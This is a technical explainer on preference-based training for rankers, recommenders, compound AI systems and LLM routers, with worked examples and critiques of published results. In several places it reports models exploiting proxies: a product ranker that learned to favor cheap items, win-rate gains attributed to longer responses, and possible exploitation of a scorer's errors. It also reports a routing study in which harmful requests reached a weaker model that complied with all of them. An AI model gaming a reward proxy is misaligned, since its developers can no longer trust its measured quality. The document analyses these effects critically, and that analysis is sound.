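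With two items, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. A program can sample a ranking by adding independent Gumbel noise to each item's score and sorting the items by the resulting values, highest first.

Suppose A, B and C are now three products, and $e$ raised to their scores gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ranker then picks the order A, B, C with probability 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.3. If C is the best product and A the worst, the right order is C, B, A, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075. Both probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so policy gradients and KL penalties work as they do for text. Sampling the order also sometimes puts low-scoring items at the top, where users can react to them, though some users see a worse list as a result.

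The model handles near-duplicates badly. If the shop lists A twice, the two listings together rank first 67% of the time instead of 50%, although shoppers have no more reason to want A.

### One list under three losses

Suppose a labeler ranks three items in the order C, B, A. The pairwise loss sums the negative log probabilities of the three comparisons. The ranker gives C a 0.40 chance of beating B and a 0.29 chance of beating A, and gives B a 0.375 chance of beating A, so the loss is 0.92 + 1.25 + 0.98 = 3.15. The Plackett–Luce loss is −ln 0.075 = 2.59. The pairwise loss is larger partly because it treats the comparisons as independent events, which assigns 21% of the probability to cycles that cannot occur in a ranked list.

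The losses also move the scores differently. A step of size 1 on the pairwise loss raises C by 1.31, lowers A by 1.34 and raises B by only 0.03, because the comparison with C lowers B almost as much as the comparison with A raises it. The Plackett–Luce step raises C by 0.80 and lowers A by 1.13. It raises B by 0.33, because B is compared only with A once C has taken first place.

Neither loss accounts for how much each mistake matters to a user who reads from the top. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is a common measure that does. An item with grade $g$ at position $p$ contributes $(2^g - 1)/\log_2(p + 1)$, and NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order. With grades of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the order A, B, C has an NDCG of 0.59.

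NDCG depends only on the order of the items, so it has no useful gradient. LambdaRank, which Burges and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by multiplying each pair's contribution to the pairwise gradient by the change in NDCG that swapping the two items would cause.

| Pair | Pairwise push | Change in NDCG if swapped | LambdaRank push |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 0.71 | 0.413 | 0.295 |
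| B over A | 0.63 | 0.102 | 0.064 |
| C over B | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.043 |

Swapping C and A would bring the best item to the top, and this swap's share of the total push rises from 37% to 73%. The effect is much stronger in long lists. For the same pair of grades, swapping the items in places 1 and 2 counts more than a thousand times as much as swapping those in places 99 and 100.

However, LambdaRank uses grades to weight pairs, and pairwise comparisons give only an order. Changing C's grade from 2 to 3, for example, would change the pairs' weights without changing the winner of any comparison.

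### Preferences from clicks

Search engines collect far more clicks than any team of labelers could produce judgments. In 2002, Thorsten Joachims proposed a way to turn those clicks into pairwise comparisons. If a user sees results A, B and C in that order and clicks only C, the user has probably read A and B and passed over them, so the program records that C was preferred to A and to B. A click on A alone yields no comparison, since the user may never have looked at B or C.

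These comparisons always favor the lower item, so a ranker trained only on them could satisfy them all by reversing every list. Developers can prevent this by adding comparisons that support the current order or by penalizing large changes to it.

Simply counting clicks has the opposite problem, because it favors whatever is already at the top. Suppose everyone looks at the first place and 30% of users look at the third. A is in first place and 20% of those who see it click it, while C is in third place and 50% of those who see it click it. Out of 100 users, 20 click A and 15 click C, so A looks better. Dividing each count by the share of users who looked gives 20 for A and 50 for C, which is the right order. A search engine can estimate those shares by randomly swapping results and measuring how the clicks change. The correction adds noise, because each click in third place is multiplied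 by more than three. It also assumes that users judge an item the same way wherever it appears, but some may click the top result because they trust the search engine.

Clicks also measure what attracts people, which may differ from what satisfies them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe how the video service Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. The question appears on about 0.5% of views and is answered less than 2% of the time, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, Li and colleagues train a separate part of the ranker on them. A DPO-style loss then moves the main scores towards the answers, using the separate part in place of the reference model. However, the question appears only after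 someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away immediately cannot report that they were dissatisfied.

### Dueling bandits

A live system can choose which comparisons to make, but users have to look at both options. In 2009, Yisong Yue, Joachims and colleagues described this as the dueling bandits problem. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the original problem is to find the best of several machines while losing as little money as possible.) At each step, the algorithm picks two options and observes which one wins. It has to find the best option while rarely showing bad ones.

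One way to measure regret, the harm from showing users worse options, is to subtract one half from the best option's chance of beating each displayed option and add up the results. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, C beats B with probability 0.73 and A with probability 0.88. Showing A and B together then gives a regret of 0.38 + 0.23 = 0.61, and showing B and C gives 0.23. Showing C alone gives no regret but also no information. A simple algorithm compares the options in turn and drops an option once the results make it clear that it is worse than another. Ordinary preference labeling has no such regret, because reading a bad response doesn't harm a paid labeler.

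Pairwise comparisons can also be between whole rankers. In interleaving, two rankers take turns adding their highest-ranked remaining item to a single list, and the ranker whose items get more clicks wins. Both rankers have items near the top, so most of the position bias cancels out.

If preferences form a cycle, no option beats all the others. The algorithm can then look for the option with the highest Borda count, or for the same kind of mixture that Nash learning finds for language models.

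### A product ranker trained on judged pairs

ShopRanker is an 8-billion-parameter ranker trained on pairwise preferences labeled by language models. Its developer, ZooWork, runs a shopping search engine called Gensmo and had plenty of real queries and products but no clean preferences. Xue and colleagues asked two language models, Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma-4-31B, to judge pairs of products. The judges had to check the query's firm requirements first, such as product type or maximum price, and only then consider style and quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept about 4,400 pairs on which both judges chose the same product each time. They then trained ShopRanker on these pairs with the pairwise loss.

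They tested it on 10,511 other pairs of products that had appeared next to each other in Gensmo's search results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro joined the two original judges for these pairs. A pair counts as gold if all three judges chose the same product, silver if two did and the third made no choice, and bronze if only one made a choice. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the right order.

| Model | All pairs | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
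|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopRanker, 8B | 83.4 | 96.5 | 86.1 | 74.8 |
| The same model before this training | 79.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 69.4 |
| Jina-m0, an open ranker | 79.2 | 90.8 | 82.9 | 70.2 |
| BM25, which matches words | 56.2 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3, a general language model | 91.9 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 84.3 |

Training on 4,400 pairs raised accuracy by 4.2 points, a good gain for a small dataset. Every model does much worse on bronze pairs, which make up 40% of the test. Many of those labels come from Gemma alone, which made a choice on 93% of the test pairs, compared with 19% for Qwen.

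ZooWork built the benchmark from its own traffic and also sells a version of the ranker, so it is hard to rule out that the test favors its product. Two of the three judges had also labeled the training data. ShopRanker's lead over Jina-m0 was 2.9 points on silver and bronze pairs that DeepSeek, the third judge, helped to decide, compared with 5.2 points on those decided only by the other two. Part of the lead may therefore come from imitating those two judges. No person checked the labels, though Claude Opus 5, which was not on the panel, agreed with 43 of the 45 it reviewed. The result shows that the ranker learned language models' judgments of what shoppers want. Establishing whether shoppers agree would require purchase data or human judgments.

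GLM-5.3 beat ShopRanker without any training on the task, but it took about 3.4 seconds per call. ShopRanker needs about 26 milliseconds to score a product, and a search engine may have to score dozens for each query.

A fast ranker can also label data for other rankers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 135,000 examples, and the two smaller ShopRankers were trained to reproduce those scores before a final round of training on judged pairs. In an earlier version of this experiment, the smallest model got 78.3% of difficult pairs right after training on a ranker's scores, and 70.7% after training on grades from a panel of large language models. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of examples, since the panel could grade far fewer with the same amount of computing.

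### Close pairs that nobody can label

Evenly matched pairs should be the most informative, as long as the items differ in substance. Xue and colleagues therefore sent the judges the pairs that their 4-billion-parameter ranker scored most similarly. The first round raised accuracy on an easier set of development pairs from 83.6% to 84.4%, but accuracy stalled in further rounds. The share of pairs that produced a usable label fell from 26% to 6%, so each label required about 17 judged pairs instead of about 4.

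The ranker had improved enough that the remaining close pairs contained either two good products or two bad ones, and the judges called them ties. The theory about informative pairs assumes that a judge always picks one product, but these judges could call a tie. The experiment also had no control group of randomly chosen pairs, so the small gain in the first round may have come just from having more labels.

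The researchers discarded the ties, although they could have used them by fitting a Rao–Kupper or Davidson model. But nobody has tested either model on these data, and some ties may mean only that the judges lacked the information to decide.

### Cheap products and stated budgets

The 4-billion-parameter ShopRanker chose correctly on 97.9% of the gold pairs whose query named a price limit. A ranker could do well on these pairs either by respecting budgets or by simply favoring cheap products. Xue and colleagues used two groups of pairs to separate these explanations. In the first group, one product is within the budget and the other is over it. In the second, both are within the budget and the more expensive one is the better match. Always choosing the cheaper product gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

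| Model | One product over budget | Both within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model before preference training | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| ShopRanker, 8B | 93.0% | 69.9% |
| ShopRanker, 4B | 92.6% | 80.8% |

Training on preferences made the 8-billion-parameter model better at rejecting expensive products but worse at choosing them when the budget allowed. It had mostly learned to prefer cheaper products. This resembles a reward model learning to favor length instead of quality, because price also correlated with preference in the ordinary test pairs, where the judges preferred the cheaper product 59% of the time.

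A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on pairs labeled by a simple price rule scored 94.7% over both groups, compared with 85.0% for the 8-billion-parameter ShopRanker. Because a budget is so easy to check, a shop can remove products over it before the ranker scores the rest, and doesn't need a learned preference for this requirement.

### Recommenders with many rejected items

Some recommenders use a language model to generate the titles of items. Such a model has a probability for each title, so DPO applies to it directly, reference model included. But one rejected title is a weak guide when thousands of others compete with the right one. S-DPO, from 2024, therefore compares a chosen item with several rejected ones at once:

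$$L_{\text{S-DPO}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y^w)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y^w)} + \sum_{i} e^{\hat r(x,y_i^l)}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This is the first step of a Plackett–Luce order, and with one rejected item it is the ordinary DPO loss. The rejected items share the downward push in proportion to $e$ raised to their implicit rewards. If C is the chosen item with an implicit reward of 0, and A and B are rejected items with implicit rewards of 1 and 0, C's score goes up by 0.79, A's goes down by 0.58 and B's by 0.21. The most tempting wrong item gets the largest correction.

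Users usually like more than one item, though, and rarely say in which order. The exact Plackett–Luce probability that all the liked items come before all the others is a sum over every order of the liked ones. Eight liked items have 40,320 orders. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace this sum with a simpler quantity. They imagine drawing as many items as the user liked, with replacement, and compute the chance of getting each liked item exactly once. For $k$ liked items, the loss is, apart from a constant,

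$$L_{\text{Mult-DPO}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{liked}} \hat r(x,y) + k \ln \sum_{\text{all } y} e^{\hat r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a user liked B and C but not A, and the weights are again 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The exact probability is 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.161. The simpler formula gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. Zhu and colleagues prove that the simpler formula never gives more than the exact value, so reducing their loss reduces an upper limit on the exact loss.

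As a side effect, the approximation pulls the scores of liked items together, although the user never said that they were equally good. Once A's weight is negligible, the exact probability is close to 1 regardless of how B and C compare. The simpler formula gives 0.5 if B and C have equal weights and 0.18 if one has nine times the weight of the other, so the loss is lower when their weights are closer.

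The next table gives NDCG for the first five recommendations from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The data are book and film ratings, and Reddit posts asking for recommendations. The version of LiPO tested here adds up the pairwise losses for every liked and rejected item.

| Training | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (BigRec) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
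| S-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| LiPO, all pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

On all three datasets, DPO with one rejected item did worse than training on demonstrations. Using many rejected items clearly helps. Mult-DPO clearly outperformed LiPO on Reddit, where users had the most liked items per request, but on Goodreads the gap was about the size of the standard error. On MovieLens, Mult-DPO only matched training on demonstrations. Most of the rejected items were items the user hadn't rated, including some the user would have liked.

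When real ratings are available, a version of the method that uses several levels of preference does better still. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the MovieLens score from 0.065 to 0.073.

### A live test

A model that generates items can search a whole catalog without a separate retriever, but the probability it assigns to an item depends on how the catalog names or codes that item. A ranker needs another system to find candidates, which it then scores and can compare with everything the user has done.

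Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RankGR*, combined the two for the shopping site Taobao. Their model generates a two-part code for each product, and a small scoring network then compares the candidate codes with the user's history. The training data have four levels: products the user bought, products they clicked, products they saw but didn't click, and products the system selected but the user never saw. A listwise loss trains the model to rank each product above all those at lower levels. Fu and colleagues call this loss listwise DPO, but it uses the log-probabilities of the codes directly, with no reference model. The model is also trained on ordinary next-token prediction, which keeps it from changing too much.

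The live test ran from 20 to 27 January 2026 on 5% of the traffic to Taobao's homepage recommendations. Compared with the previous generative model, the new system increased views of product pages by 1.08% and the number of transactions by 0.57%. Its share of the products shown to users rose from 36.8% to 49.9%. The paper gives no margins of error, though 5% of Taobao's homepage traffic is still a very large sample.

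The live test introduced the preference loss and the scoring network together, so it can't show which one helped. Offline, the share of clicked products among the top 20 candidates was 9.5% with neither, 10.0% with only the scoring network, 11.0% with only the preference loss and 12.3% with both. If the live test followed the same pattern, the preference loss contributed more, and the two worked better together than either did alone.

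### Search methods applied to language models

Researchers have also applied methods from search to language models. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a retriever, which finds plausible candidates in a large collection, and a reward model to the ranker that sorts them. Best-of-N sampling then resembles a search engine, since the language model generates candidates and the reward model ranks them. Their method, LarPO, borrows three practices from search: training on lists, using difficult wrong answers, and keeping candidates from earlier rounds. In each training round, a reward model ranks the responses, and the language model's implicit rewards serve as the scores.

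They tested three list losses. One has the same form as S-DPO, and another is the Plackett–Luce loss, which search researchers call ListMLE. The third, which they call LambdaRank, is a plain sum of pairwise losses without the weights that define LambdaRank. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds of training.

| Loss | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (DPO) | 41.4% | 36.4% |
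| One response against the rest | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Plackett–Luce | 49.8% | 38.0% |
| Sum over pairs | 43.8% | 40.3% |

The list losses did better, but they also had more data, because Jin and colleagues generated four responses per prompt for them and two for DPO. If rewards are normally distributed, the average gap in reward between the best and worst of four responses is nearly twice the gap between two random ones. Training DPO on the best and worst of four would have been a fairer comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from the extra responses.

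The headline improvement of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2 is the average of four relative gains over SimPO, which trained on fixed data. The gains varied with the starting model. With a Mistral model that had received only supervised training, the adjusted win rate rose from 21.5% to 34.9%. With the stronger Mistral Instruct model, it rose from 32.1% to 32.9%.

The results on difficult wrong answers are more useful. On school mathematics, a model learned least when the rejected response was unrelated text, more when it answered a similar problem, and most when it was a plausible but wrong answer to the same problem. This is expected, since the pairwise loss gives little weight to pairs the model already gets right. However, similar responses can also cause likelihood displacement, and ShopRanker's closest pairs had no winner. Mathematics avoids this labeling problem because an answer key can identify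 a wrong answer however convincing it looks.

Keeping responses from earlier rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate of Gemma 2 2B only slightly, from 55.1% to 56.0%. The raw win rate, as judged by an open language model, rose from 66.6% to 72.5%, but most of that gain probably came from longer responses.

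## Systems that combine a language model with other components

Many AI products pass a request through several components. A retriever may select passages for a language model to read, or a language model may write captions for an image generator. Researchers call these compound AI systems. People can compare the final outputs, but their choice doesn't show which component made one output better.

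Credit assignment means working out how much each component of a system contributed to a result. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes today, and the retriever is equally likely to pick the museum's current web page or an old guidebook. The language model answers correctly 80% of the time from the web page and 30% of the time from the guidebook, so the system is right 55% of the time. In one run, the retriever picks the web page, but the language model misreads it and gives the wrong time. In another, the retriever picks the guidebook, and the language model gives the right time anyway. The user prefers the second answer, even though it came from the worse source.

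### One probability for the whole system

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, apply DPO to all the components at once. Their method, SysDPO, has four steps:

1. Draw the system as a directed graph without cycles. The nodes are the prompt $x$, the intermediate outputs and the final outputs, and arrows lead to each output from whatever its component reads. In the museum example, arrows run from the question to the passage $y$, and from both of these to the answer $z$.

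2. Multiply the components' probabilities. If $s$ is everything the system generates in one run, $s_k$ the output of component $k$ and $\mathrm{Pa}(s_k)$ what that component reads, then

$$p_\theta(s \mid x) = \prod_k p_{\theta_k}\big(s_k \mid \mathrm{Pa}(s_k)\big)$$

The guidebook followed by a correct answer has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

3. Run the system twice, compare the final outputs, and label the whole runs $s^w$ (preferred) and $s^l$ (rejected).

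4. Put the product into the DPO loss. The logarithm turns it into a sum of implicit rewards, one for each component:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\Big(\sum_k \big[\hat r_k(s^w) - \hat r_k(s^l)\big]\Big), \qquad \hat r_k(s) = \beta \ln \frac{p_{\theta_k}(s_k \mid \mathrm{Pa}(s_k))}{p_{\mathrm{ref},k}(s_k \mid \mathrm{Pa}(s_k))}$$

Text is discrete, so ordinary training can't backpropagate a gradient through a passage or a caption. SysDPO avoids this problem because it uses only the gradient of each component's log-probability for an already recorded output.

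### The same weight for every component

The gradient for component $k$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_k} L = -\beta\,(1-p)\,\big[\nabla \ln p_{\theta_k}(s_k^w \mid \cdot) - \nabla \ln p_{\theta_k}(s_k^l \mid \cdot)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the whole system's implicit rewards give to the recorded choice. The weight $1-p$ is the same for every component, whichever one was responsible for the better answer.

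The next table shows one update on the museum comparison, with beta and the step size both set to 1. The retriever has one adjustable score for each passage, and the language model has one for each pair of passage and answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever picks the web page | 50% | 27% |
| Correct answer from the web page | 80% | 90% |
| Correct answer from the guidebook | 30% | 46% |
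| Correct answer overall | 55% | 58% |

The system improves only because the language model does. If the retriever had not become worse, the system would now be right 68% of the time. A developer who looked only at the final answers would not notice the retriever's decline.

Training on many varied comparisons corrects this. Suppose we draw pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, from the starting system. In 57% of pairs, the correct answer comes from the web page and the wrong one from the guidebook, and in 6% the reverse is true. Training therefore pushes the retriever towards the web page about nine times as often as away from it. In the other 37%, both answers come from the same passage, so the retriever's two terms cancel and only the language model changes.

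The training signal for a component is much weaker when that component matters less. If the language model were right 55% of the time from the web page and 45% from the guidebook, the retriever would get only 1.5 updates in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction. If the data lack variety, training can't separate the components' effects at all. For example, if every preferred run used the web page and a clear style, and every rejected run used the guidebook and a muddled style, changing either component would lower the loss, because the loss depends only on the sum of their implicit rewards.

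### When the intermediate outputs are missing

The version above, SysDPO-Direct, needs a record of every intermediate output. Most preference datasets contain only prompts and final responses. SysDPO-Sampling works with these by adding up the ways in which the system could have produced each response:

$$p_\theta(z \mid x) = \sum_y p_{\theta_1}(y \mid x)\, p_{\theta_2}(z \mid x, y)$$

The sum is easy to compute over two passages but impossible to compute over every text a language model might write. Wang and colleagues therefore sum over a few probable candidates. They generate these with diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for being too similar, and generate new ones after each update.

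This version also gives all components the same overall weight, but it divides the credit among the candidate intermediate outputs. The web page accounts for 0.40 of the 0.55 probability of a correct answer, or 73%, and for 0.10 of the 0.45 probability of a wrong one, or 22%. The same comparison now raises the retriever's probability of picking the web page from 50% to 62%, whichever passages the system used. The retriever would learn nothing if the language model ignored its passages, because both passages would then get equal shares.

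The candidates also have to differ. If there is only one candidate, or two identical ones, the first component's terms are the same for both responses and cancel, so that component gets no training. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary random sampling produced the answer "Haymitch Abernathy" twice for a question about a film.

### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO-Direct reaches what they call β-perfect alignment, which means that for any two final outputs

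$$\frac{P(z \succ z' \mid x)}{P(z' \succ z \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(z' \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The system would then always give more probability to the output people prefer. The proof makes the usual DPO assumptions: Bradley–Terry choices, unlimited data, sufficiently flexible components and perfect optimization. It also assumes that every combination of intermediate and final outputs has some chance of appearing in the data. The theorem therefore requires correct answers from the guidebook, even though they may look like noise.

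The last assumption is that the reference model gives every output the same probability. No useful language model does this, because one that did would write random tokens. With an ordinary reference model, even the exact optimum can favor the worse response, as when it favored A over C in the running example with beta at 4.

A uniform reference model also makes the retriever irrelevant, because the ideal joint probability of a passage and an answer then depends only on the answer. Summing over answers gives every passage the same probability, so the ideal retriever picks passages at random and the ideal language model answers equally well from any of them. The theorem therefore guarantees good final answers, but not that the retriever learns to select useful passages.

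A realistic reference model has a more sensible optimum:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \sum_z p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\, e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$$

This favors passages that tend to lead to good answers. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 higher than for a wrong one and beta is 1, the retriever picks the web page 61% of the time and the system is right 77% of the time. The case for using SysDPO in practice is therefore stronger than the theorem suggests, if the components are flexible enough.

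### Components without a usable probability

This method can train a component if we can compute the probability of its recorded output and the gradient of that probability. Language models meet this condition. A retriever meets it if it samples passages from a Plackett–Luce model, but not if it always returns the top-scoring ones. We don't need the probability for a calculator or any other frozen component, because it is the same in the trained and reference systems and cancels out of the loss.

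DPO is harder to apply to image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it in each of $T$ steps. Computing the probability of the finished image would require adding up the probabilities of every path of partly noisy images that could lead to it. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, avoids that sum. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), it applies the DPO objective to the whole path instead of the final image.

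The path's probability is a product over steps, and the network's ordinary training error can stand in for the probability of each step. To measure this error, a program adds known noise $\epsilon$ to an image and has the network predict it. With $\ell(z)$ as the squared error of that prediction for image $z$, the loss in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) is

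$$L = -\ln \sigma(-\beta T \omega \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \big[\ell_\theta(z^w) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^w)\big] - \big[\ell_\theta(z^l) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^l)\big]$$

where $\omega$ is a weight that depends on the step. Suppose training lowers the error on the preferred image from 0.12 to 0.10 and raises it on the rejected image from 0.13 to 0.15. Then $\Delta$ is −0.04, and with $\beta T \omega$ at 50 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

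The exact path loss averages over all the steps before applying the logistic function. Because $-\ln\sigma$ is convex, applying it to each step and then averaging gives a result at least as large. A program can therefore train on one random step at a time and reduce an upper bound on the loss.

The bound has the same weakness as DPO for text. If the error rises by 0.01 on the preferred image and by 0.05 on the rejected one, $\Delta$ is again −0.04, even though the model has become worse at both.

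Diffusion-DPO still improves images in practice, at least according to automatic scores. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) tested it on Stable Diffusion XL with three sets of prompts. The ImageReward score rose from 0.51 to 0.76 on the first set, from 0.67 to 0.96 on the second and from 0.60 to 0.95 on the third. Training only on the preferred images gave scores of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.70. The paper proposes a rival method, which scored higher still, so there was no incentive to overstate Diffusion-DPO's results.

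SysDPO-Direct adds these image terms to the language model's terms inside the same logistic function. SysDPO-Sampling can't use the image terms because it has to sum actual probabilities.

### Captions and images

In the first SysDPO experiment, the system had to produce three images showing something increasing, such as the ice on a lake. Llama 3 8B wrote three captions, and a version of Stable Diffusion generated an image from each. Before training, 32% of the sequences were in the right order, about twice the rate expected by chance. In one failure, the captions described a summer lake, a thin layer of ice and a frozen lake, but the first two images showed no clear progression.

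An automatic scorer rated each image from 0 to 1 for the requested quality. From the three ratings $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the researchers computed a preference score:

$$q = (a_3 - a_1) - \left|a_2 - \frac{a_1+a_3}{2}\right|$$

A sequence of images whose ratings rise evenly from 0 to 1 scores 1, and the reverse scores −1. A sequence rated 0, 1 and 0.9 scores 0.35 because the middle image's rating is far from halfway. The system generated four sequences per request, and the higher-scoring sequence in each pair counted as preferred. The paper reports 6,000 pairs, although 40 qualities with 250 requests each, and six pairs per request, would give 60,000.

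| Training | Average preference score | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 32% |
| Image model only | −0.03 | 38% |
| None, best of four sequences | 0.16 | 67% |
| Language model only | 0.23 | 65% |
| Both | 0.25 | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from training the language model. Training the image model as well raised the share in the right order by 8 points but the average score by only 0.02. The image model generates each image from its own caption alone, so better captions are the main way to coordinate the three images. For the same reason, the system can't express the theorem's ideal probabilities, which depend on how well the images fit together.

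The same scorer labeled the training pairs and evaluated the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its mistakes. It's also unclear whether the comparison used one image model throughout, because the paper's introduction attributes the 32% to Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers trained the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Two language models in sequence

In the second experiment, one small language model drafted an answer and another revised it. Both were copies of Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters. The system was trained with SysDPO-Sampling on an existing preference dataset. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained system's answers with the dataset's preferred responses and with the untrained system's answers.

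| Training | Wins against preferred responses | Wins against untrained system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | – |
| First model only | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Each model separately, with DPO | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| Second model only | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both together | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Joint training did best on both measures, but the test had only 193 prompts. In the comparison with the preferred responses, it led separate training by about six prompts. The 9-point lead in the last column is better evidence, though still from one small test. The task also suited separate training, since both models answered the same question and could learn from the same data. Wang and colleagues expect separate training to do worse where the components have more distinct roles.

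The difference between the sampling methods is too small to tell which is better. With two candidates, diverse beam search won 68.5% of comparisons against the untrained system and random sampling won 66.8%. The main result, which also used two candidates from diverse beam search, was 66.4%. Performance peaked at around step 55 and then fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to over-optimization.

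They also tried a system of three models, in which two wrote answers and the third combined them. The trained system beat the untrained version 58% of the time.

### A separate reward for each component

A developer can partly avoid the credit assignment problem by giving each component its own reward. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods, describes several ways to do this. MAPoRL trains language models that debate one another, using a separate verifier model to score each one's contributions. SiriuS keeps the intermediate steps from successful runs and trains each language model to imitate the steps it contributed.

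The SiriuS rule still judges each step by the final result. If we applied it to the museum's retriever, 27% of the "successful" retrievals would be of the guidebook. The retriever would learn to pick the web page 73% of the time, up from 50%, but copying every successful run would also preserve some mistakes from runs that succeeded by luck.

People could instead compare the passages directly and would probably choose the web page. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can judge an intermediate output without considering the components that use it. This is a good objection to judging passages by relevance alone, because a highly relevant passage may be too long or technical for a particular language model to use well.

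Local rewards are still possible, however. A program could have the language model answer ten times from each passage and use the average reward of the answers. The web page would nearly always have the higher average, even if the model misread it once. But this takes twenty answers for one question, and the rewards become outdated as the language model changes.

Local rewards seem most useful when a program or person can check a step independently, for example by testing whether a database query runs. When a step's value depends mainly on what happens next, a reward based on the system's final result is safer, though learning from it takes more data. The experiment with two Qwen models fits this view but doesn't test it properly, because its separately trained models learned from preferences over final answers and had no rewards designed for their roles.

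### Choosing which language model answers

A router sends each query to one of several language models, usually to avoid using an expensive model when a cheaper one would do. Credit assignment is simpler here. If the language models are frozen, their terms drop out of the SysDPO loss and only the term for the router's choice remains.

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained the routers in *RouteLLM* on votes from Chatbot Arena. Each router estimates from the query alone the probability that a strong model's response would beat a weak model's, and sends the query to the strong model if that probability exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold saves money but somewhat lowers the quality of the responses. One of the four routers gives each model a score for the query and calculates the probability by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the difference between the two scores.

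The dataset had about 65,000 comparisons of 64 models, so any two models were rarely compared with each other. The researchers therefore grouped the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, treating the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They also added labels for about 120,000 more pairs judged by GPT-4, at a total cost of around $700, and labels from about 1,500 MMLU exam questions with checkable answers.

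The table shows the percentage of queries the best router had to send to GPT-4 to make up half the difference in quality between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. Random routing has to send about 50% of queries to GPT-4.

| Test | Arena votes only | With added labels |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54% | 34% |

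Routers trained on human votes alone clearly helped only on MT-Bench, whose questions are the most similar to Arena's queries. Training on the added labels made the routers useful on the other two tests as well. The routers also worked on MT-Bench with newer pairs of Claude and Llama models, without retraining.

The paper's headline saving of 3.66 times is the ratio of a random router's GPT-4 calls on MT-Bench to the best router's. At that point, the system reaches 95% of GPT-4's score, only about 6 percentage points above the 89% or so that Mixtral reaches alone.

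Later tests suggest that the routers mostly recognize the type of task. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave three of the RouteLLM routers simple coding and arithmetic problems that the weak model could handle. The routers sent 92–100% of them to the strong model, GPT-4o. They would have sent fewer at a higher threshold, but at the same threshold one router sent GPT-4o only 20% of MT-Bench's writing prompts. Recognizing mathematics wouldn't help on GSM8K, where every question is mathematical, which may be why Arena votes alone didn't help on that test.

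The same study found that two of the three routers sent over 90% of a set of harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral 7B, which complied with all of them. GPT-4o refused the plain requests. Training a router on which answer people prefer does not teach it to send dangerous requests to the safer model.

More recent routers seem to have the same limitation. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods, including RouteLLM, though many of the others learn from correct answers instead of preferences. The best router either improved on GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4% or matched it at 31.7% lower cost, but several others failed to beat GPT-5 alone.

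*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that, for a group of 20 small models, the best single model averaged 68.0% accuracy on the benchmark and the best router averaged 71.9%. Using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1%, so a router could achieve nearly all of this gain over the best single model just by identifying the kind of question.

A router that always picked a model with the correct answer, when at least one of the 20 models had it, would have scored 91.6%. That is too high an estimate of what any router could achieve, because some of the models will be right by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 20 independent guesses would include the right answer more than 99% of the time.

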